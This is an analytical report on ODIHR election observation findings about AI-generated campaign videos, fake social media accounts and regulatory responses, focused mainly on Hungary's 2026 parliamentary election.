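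Before Serbia's election of 25 October 2026, ODIHR's staff recommended that the mission examine how well institutions could identify and respond to disinformation and to foreign or domestic interference, according to the news service Beta Briefing. ODIHR reported in its summary of the preliminary findings that inflammatory rhetoric and "information manipulation" online had made it harder for voters to get impartial and reliable information. The summary does not mention AI or fake accounts. "Information manipulation" could include both, but it could also mean misleading posts that people wrote under their own names, so the phrase is not evidence of deepfakes.

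Mašina's *Međunarodni posmatrači* (2026), a Serbian news report, adds that the observers described the online campaign as extensive but largely unregulated, with inadequate safeguards against information manipulation and no dedicated oversight mechanism. They also reported harassment, threats and disinformation.

In its July needs assessment, ODIHR (2026) listed changes Serbia had made to its election laws since 2023. They covered audits of the voter register, training for election officials, candidate registration, disputes and campaign finance. Serbia is outside the European Union, so its authorities cannot rely on the Digital Services Act. ODIHR will publish its recommendations in the final report.

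### What ODIHR recommended

ODIHR's recommendations on online manipulation in these elections mostly concern institutions and platforms:

| Type of measure | Country | What ODIHR asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Romania | A review of EU and national rules on platforms, and a clear legal distinction between political actors and individuals expressing opinions |
| Platform transparency | Romania | Reporting requirements that meet the need for transparency during elections |
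| Institutional co-ordination | Romania | Clear responsibilities, guidelines on permitted online activities and possibly a permanent co-ordinating body |
| Institutional co-ordination | Moldova | More openness and co-ordination among agencies that counter manipulative content |
| Preparedness | United States | Risk management tools against disinformation |
| Voluntary rules | Moldova | A code of conduct for online campaigning |

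The recommendation on platform reporting addresses late disclosure. Neither EU nor Romanian law requires platforms to report on their work in real time, and Meta announced its removal of the 660 accounts 11 days after the run-off. That was too late for voters to use the information, and ODIHR's observers had already left Romania on 25 May.

ODIHR's report on Romania describes digital and media literacy there as low, but its recommendations on the online campaign do not include voter education or labels for AI-generated content. Neither measure is among the key recommendations in ODIHR's summaries for Germany, Moldova and the United States.

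ODIHR tries to protect freedom of expression in its recommendations. It asked for effective measures against inauthentic behaviour and disinformation in Romania "while fully safeguarding space for authentic political discourse online". It also recommended more time for handling complaints about online content, because courts sometimes gave people only 30 minutes to an hour to respond. In Germany and the United States, it recommended ending criminal penalties for defamation. Without those penalties, a politician defamed by a deepfake could still sue for damages, but the state could not jail a satirist for defamation.

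Rules against deceptive behaviour are generally safer for free speech than rules against false content, because a platform can enforce them without deciding whether posts are true. But officials can misuse behaviour rules too if nobody has defined "inauthentic", as the Romanian bureau's decisions showed.

The evidence from Romania supports ODIHR's call for clearer legal definitions more strongly than its suggestion of a permanent body to monitor online campaigns and counter disinformation. ODIHR found that vague definitions led officials to remove private citizens' posts. It also found the authorities' work fragmented, but its figures do not show that better co-ordination would have caught more fake accounts. Without precise criteria and a workable right of appeal, a permanent body could repeat the bureau's mistakes at every election.

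## What did ODIHR find in Hungary in 2026?

ODIHR's evidence on AI is more specific for Hungary than for Romania, because in Hungary it named accounts that had published AI-generated videos. The official Facebook accounts of the governing party, Fidesz, and its leader, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, each posted one, and both posts disclosed the use of AI. Fidesz and its ally KDNP lost the election of 12 April 2026 after 16 years in power. TISZA, a new party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats.

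### From interlocutors' concerns to ODIHR's own finding

AI was already an issue before ODIHR's mission arrived. In December 2025, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, published *Threat Assessment of the 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections*, which has a section on the use of AI in campaigning. ODIHR opened its mission on 26 February, five days after the official campaign began, with a core team of 15 people and 18 long-term observers.

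ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026), dated 27 March, described the two videos but did not itself criticize them. It reported that many people ODIHR spoke to were worried about domestically generated AI content and disinformation, and about foreign interference.

In its preliminary statement of 13 April, ODIHR wrote that its own social media monitoring had found political actors using generative AI and manipulative material for "domestic disinformation" and to damage their opponents' reputations. It added that AI-generated videos had reinforced the polarised tone of the campaign, including fear-mongering about an opposition victory.

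The videos were on official accounts, so anyone could check that they existed. Calling them disinformation is a judgement, and in its 2021 guidelines ODIHR tells observers not to define that term. In the statement, ODIHR does not say which claims in the videos were false, and it gives no measurement of their effect on polarisation.

Throughout the campaign, the government warned about interference from Ukraine and the EU. ODIHR wrote that the government had not published evidence for these claims. It also found that most reported claims of interference, from both the authorities and the opposition, remained unsubstantiated. The people its observers interviewed were more concerned about domestic manipulation through government statements, media coverage and online campaigning.

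### What the mission monitored

The mission followed 99 political actors on Facebook and Instagram. They included the five parties with national lists and all of those parties' leaders except László Toroczkai of the far-right Mi Hazánk, whom Meta had banned from both platforms. Facebook was a sensible priority because it had just over four million visitors in February, in a country of some nine million people.

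According to ODIHR, the two videos appeared shortly before the official campaign began on 21 February. The mission started monitoring on 9 March, so it examined them after they had first circulated, perhaps because one had already prompted complaints. The videos are good evidence that leading political figures used generative AI, but they provide little evidence of how often. ODIHR did not state in its March or April reports how many AI-generated posts the 99 actors published or how many people watched either video.

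The sample also left out TikTok, whose audience was growing and where others found networks of fake accounts. It could not show what chatbots told voters either. *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* (Rónay, 2026) reports that the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with five fictional voters. The chatbots matched the Fidesz-leaning voter to Fidesz fairly easily, but often sent voters closer to TISZA to smaller parties, some of which were no longer running a national list. Such advice would not appear in politicians' posts, so even a much larger sample of their accounts would miss it.

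### Two labelled videos

In the Fidesz video, a young girl asks about her father, who is then shown being executed, apparently in Ukraine. The video also mentions the election date. On 23 February, someone complained to EU authorities that it was "emotional terror" and a direct threat to the election's integrity.

The video on Orbán's account is a deepfake. It uses AI-generated versions of Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and shows him taking a late-night call from her in which she speaks Hungarian. The Fidesz video, as ODIHR described it, features a fictional family instead.

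ODIHR also mentioned AI-generated videos about alleged TISZA plans to raise taxes or reintroduce conscription. It did not say whether those videos carried labels.

Viewers who read an AI label would know that nobody had filmed an execution or recorded a private call, but not whether Magyar was really taking instructions from Brussels or whether a TISZA government would send Hungarian men to war. A party could make the same accusations with actors or a cartoon. The execution scene could also frighten people who knew it was artificial.

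ODIHR wrote that both videos were marked as AI-generated "in the respective posts". If the labels were only in the posts and not in the videos themselves, copies downloaded and shared elsewhere would have lost them. ODIHR did not report whether this happened.

Labelling is still worth requiring, because it makes a fabricated call harder to pass off as a leaked recording. But in the two best-documented cases in Hungary, the parties had labelled their material, and ODIHR objected to the content.

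### Fourteen complaints about one video

By late March, the National Election Commission had received 14 complaints about social media content, all of them about the AI-generated Fidesz video. According to ODIHR, the commission declared 13 inadmissible and rejected the other on the grounds that the video was protected political speech. By election day, complaints about social media content had risen to 62, of which 14 were still about that video.

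The commission's ruling on the one complaint it examined is defensible. Campaigns have long used fiction about what would happen if an opponent won, and a commission that banned frightening videos could easily ban legitimate warnings too. The commission's failure to examine the other 13 complaints is more troubling.

ODIHR did not give the reason for each rejection, but it reported that the commission refused to consider any complaint about campaigning before the official campaign period, which may explain some of the rejections. The commission also commonly rejected complaints because they lacked a legal reference, sufficiently structured evidence or a personal identification number, and it did not let complainants correct even simple mistakes. Under such rules, a party could publish its most controversial video a few days before the official campaign, leave it online until the vote and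 avoid a ruling.

The commission was also politically one-sided. Seven members elected by parliament and the two delegates from Fidesz and KDNP regularly voted together, giving them nine of the 15 votes. ODIHR found that the commission made legally inconsistent decisions in other cases about the use of children in campaigning, finding violations by the opposition but not by Fidesz. Even a sound decision on the AI video was therefore unlikely to convince the government's opponents.

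### Campaigning without political advertising

Meta stopped political advertising across the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before new EU rules on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took effect. Google had announced a similar ban in November 2024. Both companies said the rules were too burdensome. Hungarian parties therefore relied mainly on organic content, which leaves no public record of a sponsor or a price.

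The bans did not stop all political advertising. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking organisation, found that 14 Fidesz candidates ran 181 advertisements on Facebook between 1 and 25 January. Facebook later classified 19 of these as political and removed them, but did not apply the ban to the other 162.

Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, published a joint election report with five other civil society groups. They wrote that Fidesz had dominated social media in earlier campaigns through advertising, and that it now tried to replace that advertising. The party organised supporters in the Fighters' Club and Digital Civic Circles to like, comment on and share its messages, and its politicians posted far more often. The six organisations wrote that the party also used networks of fake profiles.

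This strategy seems to have worked badly. One of the groups, 20k, monitored almost 900 accounts from 20 January until election day. Fidesz politicians posted twice as much as TISZA's, but TISZA candidates reached two to three times as many people. Generative AI makes it cheaper to produce posts, but this comparison suggests that posting more could not make up for a lack of interest.

The Fighters' Club also makes it difficult to count inauthentic accounts. Real supporters who share a video at a party's request are not inauthentic, but their activity might look much the same to an observer as that of fake accounts.

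### Fake accounts on TikTok

The most precise figures on inauthentic accounts in Hungary come from TikTok and Lakmusz. ODIHR relayed them in a footnote to its preliminary statement:

| Source | When | What it found | Political direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Reported February 2026 | 107 accounts based in Hungary, with 37,070 followers | Against TISZA |
| TikTok | Reported February 2026 | 45 accounts based in Ukraine, with 47,114 followers | Against Orbán and some other European politicians |
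| Lakmusz | 19 March 2026 | 17 accounts | For Fidesz and against TISZA |
| TikTok | During 2025 | Four networks, three run from Hungary and one from Ukraine | Of the Hungarian networks, two for Fidesz and one for TISZA |

These networks were far smaller than the 27,217 accounts TikTok removed in Romania. Some supported each side, though more favoured Fidesz. The 45 accounts in Ukraine do not prove that the Ukrainian government was involved. The figures do not show how many accounts were automated or posted AI-generated content.

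TikTok had already removed some of the 17 accounts by the time Lakmusz published its findings. This suggests that platforms and outside researchers were noticing some of the same activity, but nobody knows how much activity they both missed.

There is much less information about the larger platforms. Google and X did not report any large-scale manipulation to the mission, and Facebook did not respond to the mission's request for a meeting. TikTok looks worse in ODIHR's statement partly because it disclosed more. The biggest gap in the evidence on fake accounts is the lack of comparable figures for Facebook, where most of the online campaign took place.

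Political Capital and its partners made the broader claim that deepfakes, fake profiles and bots had "played a major role" in spreading campaign messages. They also wrote that Russia had used a bot network called Matryoshka and fake TikTok accounts that published AI-generated videos. The Hungarian authorities dismissed media reports of planned Russian interference, citing a lack of evidence. ODIHR's statement mentions those reports but does not confirm them.

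### A regulator with little power

Hungary's media regulator, the NMHH, is also its Digital Services Coordinator, the national body responsible for implementing the Digital Services Act. But it has no legal duty to look for disinformation or foreign interference online, and it cannot penalise the largest platforms. Under the act, the EU authorities are mainly responsible for those platforms.

The NMHH can receive complaints about platforms from the public, but it told ODIHR that it expected people to use a platform's own complaints procedure first. For example, a voter who objected to the execution video would have had to complain to Facebook and wait for an answer before turning to the NMHH, which could not fine Facebook. The official campaign lasted 50 days, and the NMHH did not report accepting any complaints during the election period.

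The Digital Services Act, which is better suited to countering covert networks, would have been of limited use against the two videos because it does not make misleading political videos illegal. The election commission had ruled that the execution video was protected speech.

The NMHH met election officials, the National Cybersecurity Center, the courts and others in summer 2025 to agree on crisis procedures. On 5 March it held a consultation that included four major platforms. But the main institutions held no regular joint meetings during the election period and published nothing about their preparations or actions. The NMHH said it had not identified any incident that required a crisis response.

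The Sovereignty Protection Office, which the Orbán government had established to investigate foreign influence, asked Meta about allegations that its algorithm favoured TISZA. On 18 March, in the middle of the campaign, the office announced an investigation into Facebook. ODIHR learned that the office had not first consulted the NMHH, the regulator with formal responsibility.

From 16 March, fact-checkers and other local organisations could report problematic content to the platforms faster, through a Rapid Response System under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. They focused on fake profiles and unlawful political advertisements, and the platforms decided what to do about them. The Hungarian Digital Media Observatory, which took part, published no interim findings before election day, so voters could not tell whether the system was working.

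ODIHR concluded that co-ordination was inadequate and that the authorities had failed to act on complaints or educate voters about manipulative content. The criticism is fair, but a more active state response would also have been risky. ODIHR found in the same statement that the government had blurred the line between state and party, so giving officials more power to remove "disinformation" could have harmed the opposition more than the AI videos did.

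### What Fidesz and the government said

ODIHR's March and April reports do not mention Fidesz defending the videos, but they do record Fidesz's argument, dramatised in the videos, that only it could keep Hungary out of the war. Orbán told a rally on 15 March that voters had to choose "me or Zelenskyy", the Ukrainian president. He also said that Ukrainians were funding TISZA.

In February, Hungary's ombudsperson asked the Constitutional Court to declare that the new EU rules on political advertising did not apply in Hungary, arguing that they conflicted with the constitution and created legal uncertainty. Fidesz submitted a brief in the case. A local civil society group argued in its own brief that the EU and Hungarian rules covered different matters and that EU law took priority. Political Capital and its partners accused the government and state institutions of sabotaging the EU rules.

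### Did the videos influence voters?

Fidesz lost the election, but this does not show that the videos had no effect, since the party might have done even worse without them. Neither ODIHR nor the Hungarian groups compared voters who had seen the videos with similar voters who had not.

*Breaking the Spell* (2026), by the pro-democracy campaign network D-Hub, was more definite. It called Orbán's use of AI a "flop" that failed to persuade, and reported that Magyar had used little AI-generated content and had turned Fidesz's AI propaganda into memes. This is a plausible account of how a campaign can respond to a labelled video, because everyone already knows who made the video. But D-Hub collects lessons for opponents of authoritarian governments, and the election result is weak evidence about any single tactic.

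Political Capital and its partners put more weight on the economy. Living standards had fallen for most voters since 2022 and public services had deteriorated, while Magyar had built a strong organisation in rural areas. They concluded that Fidesz's information machinery could not override voters' discontent, and that campaigning in person was more powerful.

That explanation is more convincing than the idea that voters were not fooled by AI. Voters also saw the videos' messages on billboards, in official letters and on television. So even if a survey had found that fear of war moved some people towards Fidesz, it would have been very hard to tell how much of that fear came from an AI-generated execution scene.

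### The final report

ODIHR published its final report on 30 November. In the accompanying press release, ODIHR (2026) again criticised "insufficient efforts by the authorities to protect the online space and counter disinformation", which it said had undermined public confidence. The release does not mention AI.

ODIHR lists ten key recommendations, none of them specific to AI, social media platforms or fake accounts. It may have made a less prominent recommendation on AI that is not in this list.

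Several of the ten recommendations would still help. ODIHR asked Hungary to ensure that election bodies examine the substance of complaints and give consistent reasons for their decisions. This could have given the 13 inadmissible complaints a proper hearing, whatever the outcome. ODIHR also asked for detailed campaign finance reports before election day. If the required categories are specific enough, these reports could show what parties spend on producing and promoting videos.

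ODIHR's priorities are reasonable given its mission's other findings. The government and Fidesz together received about 65% of news airtime on M1, the main public news channel, and this coverage was mostly neutral or positive. TISZA received about 29%, and its coverage was mostly negative. A rule on AI-generated content would not have changed that imbalance.

The recommendations now go to a government led by the man depicted in one of the videos. TISZA has enough seats to change the constitution without other parties' votes. ODIHR's first recommendation is to review the constitutional and legal framework through inclusive public consultation, and any new rules on AI in campaigns would need the same scrutiny.
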